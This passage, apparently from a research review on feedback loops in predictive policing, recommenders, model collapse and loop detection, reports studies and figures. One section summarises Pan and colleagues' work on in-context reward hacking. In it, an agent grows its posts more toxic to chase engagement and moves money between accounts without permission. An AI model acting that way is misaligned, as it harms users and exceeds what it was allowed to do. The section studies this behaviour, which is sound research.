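This gives *x* = 0.27, so B gets 73 percent of the patrols. Its fair share is 67 percent, and with discoveries alone it would end up with 100 percent. The loop still distorts the result, but it no longer runs away. For the two Oakland areas, the paper's formula implies an error of only about 3 percentage points.

The paper is more pessimistic than that, partly because PredPol behaved worse than the urn model. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, it seemed to remain prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents in the data. They also made the generous assumption that calls from the public match true crime and don't depend on where the police are. Isaac cites findings against both parts of this assumption. Across 26 large American cities, a police force 10 percent larger per head was associated with a 1.54 percent higher reporting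 rate for household larceny, which would strengthen the loop. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude, so heavy policing may also discourage reporting.

### Throwing discoveries away

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose drawing a second ball when the officer finds a crime and adding the new record only if that ball belongs to the *other* district.

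Suppose 90 of 100 visits go to A and 10 to B, and in both districts one visit in ten finds a crime. Officers make nine discoveries in A and one in B. The second draw keeps an A discovery 10 percent of the time and a B discovery 90 percent of the time, so on average 0.9 of a record enters from each. New records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates however unevenly patrols are divided, and the gain on them falls to zero. Reported incidents skip the second draw because they don't depend on where officers patrol, and those from the unvisited district count in full.

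This correction discards eight of the ten discoveries. Survey statisticians get the same result without discarding data by weighting each observation by one over its chance of selection (the Horvitz–Thompson estimator), although the rare visit to B then carries a great deal of weight. Both methods change only the input data, so a department could apply them to software whose code it can't access. In 300 simulated years of PredPol, patrol shares swung wildly without the correction but fluctuated around the right value with it.

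The correction faces two practical obstacles. First, the simulation picked each day's district by chance, whereas PredPol sends officers to the top-scoring boxes. A box below the cutoff has no chance of a directed visit, and no weight can make up for the missing observations. Second, the correction adjusts for how often officers visit, but not for what they do there. If officers in A search three times as many people per visit, A's recorded counts will still be too high.

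### Simulated cities

Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To Predict and Serve?* (2016) made the loop famous. According to Isaac's dissertation, the two ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records and compared its targets with a separate estimate of where drug users lived, built from a national health survey and a synthetic population. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the police records and the algorithm's targets both clustered in West Oakland and Fruitvale. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, and other groups at about 1.5 times the White rate.

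None of that requires a loop, because a program that ran only once on those records would have picked the same places. Lum and Isaac introduced the loop in a second run by adding a 20 percent chance of further discoveries in the boxes that the algorithm had targeted. The algorithm then assigned those boxes a steadily higher likelihood of crime. This result is informative about the direction of the effect but not its size, because the 20 percent was an assumption.

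The Markup (2021) points out that the study used no predictions that PredPol had issued to a police force. Critics also objected that drug crime was the wrong test for this software. Isaac answers that drug crime was the only type with an outside estimate for comparison, and that a PredPol lobbyist, in correspondence with San Francisco's police, had listed it among the crimes the company could predict. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human rights group where both authors worked, makes a point that is more relevant here, which is that the loop doesn't depend on the map of drug users being right. Even a representative dataset would stop being representative once patrols followed the algorithm and officers recorded what they found.

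Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, placed simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so that no cell was truly worse than another. Police recorded about 30 percent of crimes by default, and a larger share where the algorithm predicted more crime. By day 48 the cells had separated into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, and in some runs the split was visible by day 10. The cells did not separate when the extra recording was small compared with the default rate. With no police recording at all, the algorithm correctly treated the crime as background.

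Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create a biased loop without biased data. Their last test suggests that the input from patrols was the cause, since the same model worked properly once that input was removed. One of their runs also had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per cell, far more than would occur in a few city blocks. When they used counts resembling real police data from England, the self-reinforcement was weaker and the model failed to converge, a result they call inconclusive.

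The European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) built a simulation for *Bias in algorithms* (2022) to find out when loops form. It varied how often people report crime, how patrols are distributed, how visible crime is to officers, and where crime truly occurs, taking some of the values from victim surveys. It also compared algorithms and remedies. FRA concluded that biased crime records can grow more biased over time as police detect crime mainly where the predictions send them, but noted that real applications are likely to be more complex than its model. The basic urn model leaves out visibility, which matters because two districts with equal crime can differ in how much of it happens on the street.

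These simulations all compare an algorithm with the truth, but a police chief has to compare it with what the department would otherwise do. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method in Baltimore with ordinary hot-spot policing, which maps where past crimes were densest, using either one month or one year of records. Each simulation covered 300 days of real crime data and ran 20 times in each of eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without public reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting any crime there.

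PredPol detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight settings. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in policing relative to crime, but that gap tended to widen over time. The table gives the number of settings, out of eight, in which each measure of inequality grew.

| Measure | PredPol | Hot spots, one month | Hot spots, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
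| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

By the last day, hot-spot policing with a year of records was the most accurate method in six settings. The longer record probably helps for the same reason that the urn moves so slowly when every ball is kept. Surprisingly, PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when trained on aggravated assaults, but mostly towards White ones when trained on all crimes. So the Oakland result needs a new test before it can be applied to another city or another kind of record.

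Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's police records as a complete and accurate record of crime and applied one reporting rate to every neighbourhood. They also left out any effect of patrols on crime. The urn model and the Oakland simulation leave out this effect too, and it is the one simplification that field data can address.

### Arrests in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from the algorithm or a human analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

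The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ detectably between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions (*p* = 0.70) or inside the boxes (*p* = 0.40), but the number of arrests inside the boxes did differ.

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst days | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
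| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

(The North Hollywood figures adjust for its smaller number of algorithm days.)

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the near-doubling of arrests to the algorithm's accuracy. Its boxes contained two to three times as many reported crimes, so arrests per crime were level or lower. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that patrols didn't also increase the number of crimes reported. Chapman and colleagues note that PredPol's developers and their affiliates ran this line of trials, which is a reason to want a replication, even though the trials were randomised.

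The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not greatly change who got arrested, but the counts inside the boxes are small. Across the three divisions, Black people made up 49 percent of arrests on analyst days and 56 percent on algorithm days, a difference that could easily be chance but could also be real. Analysts also send officers to places with a record of crime, so the trial can't show what either method does compared with patrols that ignore those records.

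The experiment is even weaker as a test for a loop. The method changed from day to day, but the algorithm and the analysts used the same city's crime records. If patrols on algorithm days had altered those records, the changes would have fed into both sets of maps, and the difference between the two would have understated the effect. The system also learned from reported crimes, not arrests, so the doubled arrests were never fed back into it. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be warranted if a department feeds in arrests or crimes that police have discretion over.

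### Boxes that officers never saw

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) came closer to measuring how patrols affect police records. Jabri studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol marked 24 boxes per district in each shift. On 20 November 2019, the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used to generate the day-shift map, and the boxes moved. PredPol's software kept computing the old map in the background, but nobody sent it to officers. Jabri could therefore compare the boxes officers received before the change with those they would have received afterward under the old map, adjusting for each box's history and for whether it was on the new map.

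The results are per 1,000 boxes in a shift:

| Outcome | Usual level in a PredPol box | Effect of sending the box to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| Calls reporting shots fired | 0.49 | +0.58 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.78 (weak evidence) |

Serious crime fell by almost a third, and it fell in the surrounding boxes too, so it doesn't seem to have moved there. A second method, comparing boxes just above and just below the estimated cutoff, also showed a fall. But arrests for serious violent crime fell among White people with no matching fall among Black people, and there was some evidence of additional traffic arrests of Black people. Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went, so these are the effects of putting a box on the map, whether or not a car went there.

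Patrols can lower some of the forecast's future inputs and raise others. Where they deter burglary and robbery, a forecast of those crimes is partly self-defeating, because a box flagged today is less likely to be flagged tomorrow. Shots-fired calls rose instead, and because they were among the inputs, they could make a box more likely to be flagged again. Traffic incidents also rose, but this jurisdiction didn't use them as inputs.

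One extra shots-fired call raises a box's score and may keep it on the map for more shifts. At most, it would keep the box on the day-shift map for all 365 days of PredPol's suggested training period. At 0.58 extra calls per 1,000 shifts, that would produce roughly 0.2 further calls, a gain well below 1. Most boxes stayed on the map for much less time, and nearly half of those on the original map appeared for fewer than six day shifts in nine months. The rate of 0.58 is an average, and patrols might behave differently in the 6 percent or so of boxes that were on the map for more than 100 shifts. Still, the estimate makes a runaway loop look unlikely in that city with those inputs.

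### What the runaway result depends on

The simulations and the field studies disagree less than they seem to, because they include different things in the loop. Suppose a district has 100 crimes a month, of which 40 are recorded, and extra patrols raise the recorded share to 60 percent. If the patrols deter nobody, recorded crime rises to 60 and the loop reinforces itself. If they prevent a third of the crimes, recording 60 percent of the remaining 67 gives 40 again. If they prevent more than a third, recorded crime in the district falls below 40.

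The first effect is small for burglary, because victims report it whether or not a patrol car is nearby, but the second can be large. The opposite is true for drug possession. The urn model therefore describes a department that forecasts drug offences, traffic violations or arrests much better than one that forecasts car theft. The other conditions that favour a runaway loop are a short memory, real differences between districts, and a rule that sends all patrols to the top-ranked places.

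A predictive policing system with low gain can still be unfair. Semsar and colleagues describe a study of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated forecasts based only on victims' reports. Districts where people reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots than their true crime warranted. Patrols don't contribute to this error, so removing the incidents police discover from the data would not fix it.

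No field study described above measured the full loop, from an extra patrol to the records it creates and from those records to the next map, over many rounds. The Los Angeles trial randomised the map but pooled the records, and Jabri measured the first step but didn't trace the second. Semsar and colleagues, reviewing the research in 2026, wrote that few people had examined how bias develops over time in real deployments. One reason, according to The Markup, is that the companies haven't released their raw data. A department could measure the loop by randomly leaving some high-scoring boxes off the map and tracking how each box's later scores changed.

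### Predictive policing in 2026

Almost 60 American cities used PredPol in 2015, according to Jabri. Isaac cites a 2016 survey in which more than 30 of the country's 50 largest police forces had deployed a predictive system or were exploring one. Some of the best-known users of such software later dropped it. Chapman and colleagues describe police forces doing so after a public outcry, and similar systems taking its place.

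Predictive policing has continued even though the product lost its good reputation. In July 2026 Jillian Snider, in the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, called it one of the most debated and most frequently misunderstood policing strategies. Semsar and colleagues write that Baltimore began using predictive tools around 2018 and now uses AI more in law enforcement than before. Dubai police use AI maps to guide patrols in real time, Ali reported in November 2026 in *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time*. A map driven by emergency calls would be less prone than most to a feedback loop, at least while the calls don't depend on where the patrols are.

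Other new uses look riskier. A September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media into the US Border Patrol, whose predictive policing units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime. Almost everything these stops turn up is a discovered incident. If the units use those finds to choose which drivers to stop next, they will have no reports from burglary victims elsewhere to correct their choices.

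## Systems retrained on their own output in simulation and in the laboratory

The field studies of policing each measured only part of a loop. On a computer, a researcher can run the whole loop hundreds of times, switch off one link and compare the results. Most of these experiments concern recommenders, which retrain on the choices people make from recommended items, and generative models, which may train on text or images that earlier models produced.

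### Two studies of simulated shoppers

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, built an artificial shop from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. They trained a recommender on six months of real purchases, then simulated two years of shopping in which customers bought on the same days as the real ones and bought the same number of items. For each item, a customer followed the recommender with a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*, and picked from the 20 products it ranked highest for them. Otherwise the customer chose without it from a mixture of bestsellers, old favourites and unfamiliar products. The program logged every purchase and retrained the recommender at the end of each month to produce new lists.

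The study measures variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over products and close to 1 when nearly all go to a few. As the adoption rate rose from zero to 100 percent, customers' individual purchases became more varied on average, with the Gini falling by 11 to 35 percent depending on the algorithm. But for most algorithms, the shop's total sales became more concentrated, and their Gini rose by up to 28 percent.

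A recommender can make each customer's purchases more even while concentrating the shop's sales on fewer products. If ten customers each buy mostly a different favourite product, the ten products sell about equally. A recommender that persuades all ten customers to divide their spending among the same three bestsellers has both effects. One algorithm, LightGCN, did almost exactly this. At full adoption it recommended only the 20 most popular products, and the overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled. But with NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm in the test, the overlap fell by a third, and sales at full adoption were about as concentrated as with no recommender.

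Four months later, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, seemed to report the opposite. The researchers simulated 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm, with eight recommenders. This time they also held the adoption rate fixed and followed each simulation month by month. Individual variety fell steadily in both datasets, and they concluded that the gain seen in end-of-run comparisons was "illusory".

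Some invented Gini values show how both results can be true:

| Adoption rate | Start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 100 percent | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The 2025 study compared the numbers in the last column, where more adoption goes with more variety. The 2026 study also compared the numbers along each row, where variety falls over time. In its simulations, adoption mainly affected where each row started, and the numbers then rose similarly across rows.

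"Illusory" is therefore too strong. Measuring a recommender's effect on its customers requires comparing them with customers who don't use it, which means reading down a column. The rise along the rows occurred at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody ever takes a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the whole explanation. The simulated customers have a loop of their own, because 40 percent of the products they consider when choosing alone are the ones they already buy most.

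Part of the rise may also come from how the Gini coefficient is calculated. If a customer buys coffee and one product that is new to them every month, the Gini of their purchase history rises from 0.36 after six months to 0.47 after thirty, because the coffee purchases accumulate on one product. It rises even though the customer keeps trying new products at the same rate.

The evidence that the recommender concentrates sales is stronger for the shop as a whole. On the Amazon data, the final Gini coefficient for total sales under an algorithm called SpectralCF was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. The changes on Last.fm were much smaller, probably because its listeners choose among 9,254 artists and overlap little to begin with. In both datasets, the concentration of sales grew more slowly over time, so the loop seems to settle rather than run away. In experiments with real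 users, the variety of each person's choices rose in some cases and fell in others.

### Errors that shrink because people follow the model

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, studied what happens to a model's errors when its predictions get into its training data. One of their examples is a house price model that learns from sales that its own valuations influenced. If a house would otherwise have sold for 300,000, but the model values it at 330,000 and the buyer pays that price, the model's recorded error is zero, and the next model learns from that sale.

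Their main theorem follows the distribution of errors from round to round. In the simplest case, if *f*₀ is the distribution at the start, the distribution in round *t* is

*f*ₜ(*x*) = ψₜ · *f*₀(ψₜ*x*)

The number ψₜ controls how tightly the errors cluster around zero. If ψₜ grows without limit, the errors concentrate at zero, and if it shrinks to zero, they spread out without limit. If it settles at some positive value, the spread settles too.

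Veprikov and colleagues tested this with simple regression models on artificial data, varying two quantities. *Usage*, *p*, is the share of new records that a prediction has influenced. *Adherence*, *s*, sets how widely outcomes scatter around the prediction, compared with the model's current errors, so a low value means that people follow the model closely. If we ignore sampling error and assume that untouched records keep arriving, the set-up reduces to

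error variance next round = *ps* × variance this round + (1 − *p*) × original variance

The gain is *ps*. This rough version agrees with what the experiments found in three cases:

| Usage | Adherence | Gain | Rough prediction | Result in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Errors vanish | Errors bunch at zero |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Variance settles at 99% of its original level | Almost no change |
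| 1 | 3 | 3 | Variance triples each round | Errors spread without limit |

(The paper calls the shrinking case a positive loop and the spreading case a negative one, which is a different use of the words from a positive or negative gain.)

The case in the top row is the most deceptive, because an operator would see accuracy improving every month. As with other self-fulfilling predictions, the error falls because people follow the model, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model has learned more about the world. The rough formula suggests that keeping half the records untouched would prevent the variance from settling below half its original level, so recorded errors that fall almost to zero would be a sign that few untouched records remain.

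Real users don't follow predictions with a constant probability, as Veprikov and colleagues acknowledge, and may trust some predictions more than others. The paper's results show which quantities matter, but an operator would still have to measure usage and adherence in their own system.

### How a model forgets by copying itself

A shrinking spread damages a generative model differently, because the model is supposed to reproduce the variety of its training data. *Model collapse* is the usual name for the loss of quality or variety when successive models train on the output of earlier ones.

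A corpus of ten words can show how retraining on a model's own output loses a word. Suppose "dock" appears eight times and "quay" twice. The first model learns only these proportions and generates ten new words, each with a 20 percent chance of being "quay". The second model learns from those ten words alone, and so on. There is an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) that the first model generates no "quay". In a typical run, the number of times "quay" appears might go 2, 3, 1, 1, 0, after which no later model can produce the word.

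*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses this process. Each round's count is a random draw based on the last round's proportion. Once a run produces only "dock" or only "quay", it can't change, so every run ends in one of these two states. About 80 percent end with only "dock" and 20 percent with only "quay".

Each run has lost one of its two words, but averaged over many runs, "quay" still makes up 20 percent of the words, the same share as in the original. This is why *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats average error as a poor guide to what happens in the single sequence of models that a developer trains.

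The loss is slower when each model learns from more data. On average, the chance that two randomly chosen words differ falls by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* per round, where *n* is the number of words in each dataset. It halves in about seven rounds with ten words, and in about 690 with a thousand. Suresh and colleagues also prove that a word that appeared λ times in the original corpus has at least a 1 − *e*^(−λ/*k*) chance of surviving *k* rounds:

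| Times in the original corpus | Survives 10 rounds | Survives 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 10% | at least 1% |
| 10 | at least 63% | at least 10% |
| 100 | at least 99.9% | at least 63% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use a similar calculation in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* to argue that total collapse is no practical threat. They estimate that with as much text as the web contains, people could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. This is reassuring about common words, but much less so about rare ones, which can vanish within a few rounds however large the rest of the corpus is.

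### The experiments that made collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published the best-known experiments on the subject in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, July 2024). They took OPT-125m, a language model that was tiny by the standards of the time, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process.

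Each generation's score was its *perplexity* on real text, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on real articles had cut the perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained without real data, lost part of that gain. The loss was minor when each generation also received a random 10 percent of the original data. In the most quoted result, the ninth generation was given a passage about medieval church towers and continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

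The models' output had come to contain more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, and also some that the original would never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues describe an early stage of collapse, in which rare material disappears, and a late stage, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data. They attribute both stages to errors that build up over the generations because of finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

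Another cause may be their use of beam search to generate the text. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so it leaves out unusual text even when the model has learned it. To rule out repeated phrases as the explanation, they penalised repetition, and the perplexity doubled. They did not report a comparison with plain random sampling. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, later found that more conservative sampling made models worsen faster.

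### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected mainly to the assumption that each generation's output replaces the earlier data, which in practice remain available after a model is trained. They compared replacement with accumulation, in which generated data build up alongside the real data.

In language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters trained on short children's stories, error on test data rose when generated text replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when generated text was added to it. The "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests only whether a chain of models stays close to its starting data. Adding text also gives later models more to learn from, so the team checked whether size alone explained the difference by training some models on equally large datasets made up entirely of generated text. Those models still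 got worse, though more slowly.

A simpler model, in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to its data, shows why. Under replacement, every round adds a full dose of sampling error. Under accumulation, the new batch in round *i* is only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise moves the fit by only 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. A growing dataset that is entirely generated falls in between and adds 1/*i*. In units of the first model's error, the totals come to roughly:

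| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| Growing, all generated | 2.9 | 5.2 | No limit, but slow |
| Real data plus all past output | 1.5 | 1.6 | At most 1.64 |

In the bottom row, the real data's share of the total shrinks towards zero, yet the error stays bounded. So, at least in this simple model, a developer who keeps the original data doesn't also need to keep its share fixed.

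Accumulation worked less well for images. Models trained on photographs of faces still got worse over successive rounds, though more slowly than under replacement. They continued to generate men and women but apparently stopped generating details such as glasses and accessories. One would expect this loss of rare material from the table of surviving words, and a bound on average error doesn't prevent it.

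### What remains in dispute

By 2025 much of the argument was about what "collapse" meant. Schaeffer, who had also worked on the accumulation paper, and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Two teams even disagreed about the same graph, which showed an image model's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen at all, and the other said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

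*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that generated data making up as little as 0.1 percent of a dataset can stop a model from improving as the dataset grows. This is also consistent with the results on accumulation, because an error that stops falling is still bounded. The same model could gain little from more data without deteriorating over the generations.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect average error to stay under control in practice, because developers keep old data, add new data and filter both. They also expect some rare material to disappear, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. Their forecast depends on their judgement of which experimental conditions are realistic, and they admit that others might weigh the conditions differently. The forecast concerns initial training on web-scale data. A company that repeatedly tunes a small model on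 its own output and throws away the earlier data is much closer to the conditions of the *Nature* experiment.

Larger experiments have since tested single rounds of training on generated text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Given enough data, models trained on a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Models trained only on textbooks that a model had written from scratch did much worse. Rephrasing keeps the content of a human document, which probably explains part of the difference.

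*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and reports on small models trained entirely on generated text based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One with about 600 million parameters came within 0.7 points of a similar-sized model, Qwen3-0.6B, on open-ended tasks and within 4.7 on multiple-choice ones, after far less training. But the developers ran into the narrowing problem. When one large model wrote all the questions for the dataset, the wording became repetitive, so they used a purpose-trained model instead and randomly varied the type, style and difficulty of each question.

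These results show that generated data are not always harmful. They provide little evidence about repeated loops, because each model trained on generated text only once, and that text drew on human writing.

Research published later in 2026 mostly treats collapse as conditional. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as inevitable when models train on generated data alone, and avoidable with a high enough share of real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the outcome depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains, and how the size of the training set changes, as well as on repetition. Nobody has established how much rare material disappears under the conditions in which large developers work.

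### A loop inside one task

A language model can be part of a loop even if nobody retrains it. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, may change a file, a web page or a bank balance and then read the result before its next step, so its input includes the effects of its earlier output.

Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt studied such loops in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one simulation, a model that could see its earlier Twitter posts rewrote posts to make them more engaging. Over successive rounds, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. The other experiments used simulated tools that returned errors. For example, an agent that can't pay a bill because the account is short of money may move funds from another account without permission.

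A test that examines only the model's first answer would miss both problems, since the first post may be mild and the first attempt at payment is what the user asked for. These loops are unusually easy to test because a developer can restart the same task from the same point many times, hide the earlier posts in half of the runs, and compare the results. The harm can outlast the task, since the posts may stay online, where another company could collect them as training data.

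### From a possible loop to an actual one

Simulations are good at showing that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect. In the artificial shop, sales became concentrated on a few products as customers followed the recommender more often, even though no product changed in quality or price. Such concentration therefore need not reflect better products. A single simulation can also disprove a general claim. NeuMF made customers less alike, so not every recommender that learns from its own customers makes them more alike.

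Neither result shows that a loop is operating at Amazon. The simulation started from real purchase histories, but Barlacchi and colleagues assumed the adoption rates and the rule by which customers choose for themselves, and these are the parts that close the loop. The simulated customers had no brand loyalty and ignored price.

If a real system resembles a simulated one, that is only weak evidence that the same process is at work in both. A shop's sales may become concentrated on a few products because of its recommender, or because one supplier ran a successful advertising campaign, and a simulation with the right settings could match the sales figures in either case. To find the cause, the shop would need to know what its customers would have bought if they had seen a different list of recommendations.

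## Detecting a loop by adding randomness to a system's output

An online shop can't see what its customers would have bought from a different list of recommendations, but it can randomly change some of the lists. Random changes are unrelated to what customers already like, the season or a supplier's advertising. If sales later differ between the changed and unchanged lists by more than chance would explain, the changes caused the difference.

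Researchers have added randomness at different points in the loop. The operator of a running system can add a little noise to each prediction and check whether the next predictions change with the noise. For a stream of new cases, the operator can reverse the predictions for whole groups on a schedule and check whether the mix of arriving cases changes on the same schedule. An organisation that hasn't deployed a model yet can assign predictions to people at random and compare their outcomes.

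### Noise in the published predictions

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, begin with the example of a search engine whose classifier recognises "newsy" results. The classifier has learned that news gets a lot of clicks. If the search engine displays high-scoring results prominently, they get more clicks, and their scores rise again. An engineer could test for this loop by turning off the prominent placement for a while. But in a large system where many classifiers use one another's output, nobody can list every path by which a score might feed back into the classifier that produced it, and it may not be clear what the rest of the software should do without the score.

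The system keeps running but publishes slightly wrong scores. Suppose a page scores 1.20 today. The program draws a random number, say +0.08, publishes 1.28, and records the 0.08. Tomorrow it scores the page again. If published scores have no effect on later ones, tomorrow's scores will be unrelated to today's noise. If the loop has a gain of 0.5, pages that received +0.08 will score 0.04 higher, on average, than they would have without it.

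With many pages, the gain is the slope of a straight line fitted to these pairs:

estimated gain = covariance of the noise and the next prediction / variance of the noise

standard error ≈ natural spread / (noise spread × √number of cases)

The natural spread is the standard deviation of the next prediction from all causes other than the noise. With a natural spread of 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 100,000 cases, the standard error is 0.5 / (0.1 × √100,000), or about 0.016, so a gain of 0.1 would be obvious. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.16, and a true gain of 0.1 could easily produce an estimate of −0.1 or 0.3.

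The next table uses this formula in reverse to give the number of cases an operator needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a loop. It assumes the usual 5 percent significance level and a natural spread of 0.5.

| True gain | Cases needed with noise of 0.1 | Cases needed with noise of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 780 | 130 |
| 0.1 | 19,600 | 3,100 |
| 0.02 | 490,000 | 78,000 |

A strong loop is therefore cheap to find. Halving the gain quadruples the number of cases, and so does halving the noise.

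An operator can also reduce the natural spread by removing the part of tomorrow's score that today's score predicts. A page that scores 3 today, for example, will probably score about 3 tomorrow. Wager and colleagues first estimate tomorrow's score from today's unaltered one, then fit the line to the difference between the actual score and the estimate. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 across all pages but only 0.5 around the estimate, this step cuts the standard error from 0.063 to 0.016. Getting the same improvement from more data would take 16 times as many cases.

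The method also works when the response is curved or has jumps. Adding noise makes it possible to estimate the slope near each score, and joining these slopes gives the curve. In the school with the 70 percent cutoff, a point or two of noise would push some pupils at 69 or 71 across the cutoff, revealing the jump in the response. Detecting the jump requires enough pupils near the cutoff, and in the paper's simulations the estimates were best where most of the predictions lay.

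Adding noise can't reveal an effect that is the same in every case. If publishing a score, whatever its value, raised tomorrow's scores equally for pages that received positive noise and pages that received negative noise, the slope would still be zero.

The pilot study tested the method on artificial feedback, so the evidence is weaker than the search-engine setting suggests. Wager and colleagues took roughly 100,000 records from the logs of a working classifier, fitted the model to half of them, and added feedback to the other half. They used about six rules, each of which raised one of the model's inputs by a random amount after a positive prediction. Over five simulated periods with noise of 0.1, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules violated its assumption that feedback adds to the next score. It also did well in six further simulations, one of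 which had no feedback. The statistics therefore work, at least on data like these, but the pilot can't show whether the search engine's outputs were affecting its own inputs.

The model's weights stayed fixed in the pilot, so feedback could reach a page's next score only through that page's own data. Many of the loops in earlier sections instead run through retraining, where one case's outcome slightly shifts the score of every case. If the noise is independent across cases, the upward and downward shifts nearly cancel, and the slope will be close to zero however strong the loop is. To measure such a loop, an operator has to move many predictions in the same direction at once, as Gao and colleagues did when they deployed slightly altered versions of a whole model.

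The regression also measures effects only one period ahead. In the fuel-buying example where outcomes responded slowly, a one-week test missed four-fifths of the eventual effect. An operator who suspects slow effects could keep each case's noise unchanged for several periods.

### What the noise costs

Operators often object that adding randomness means making a working product worse on purpose. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports a measurement of this effect on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The team randomised the reserves, which determine how good an advertisement must be to appear in the prominent position on a results page. For each page view, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95 percent of cases. The team collected 22 million pages over five weeks.

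The noise slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements per page compared with pages without randomisation, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly. Fairly heavy noise therefore did little measurable harm, although a company with less traffic would have more trouble telling a small loss from none.

The team could also use the random data to estimate the effects of settings they had not chosen in advance. To estimate the effect of lower reserves, they gave more weight to the pages that drew low multipliers. They checked the result against a separate group of pages where reserves were about 18 percent lower, and the two agreed closely. The estimates quickly became too uncertain to use outside the range that the multipliers had covered. Likewise, adding small noise to a system in a loop can't show how people would respond to a big change.

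But this experiment would have missed most feedback by design. Bottou and colleagues wanted to measure the immediate effect of the reserves, without any reaction from users or advertisers, so they drew a new multiplier for every page view. One person might see a page full of advertisements and then a page with few, so nobody had much reason to change their habits. To detect a loop in which users learn to ignore advertisements or advertisers change their bids, an experiment would have to keep each user or advertiser on the same multiplier for weeks.

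### Reversing predictions on a schedule

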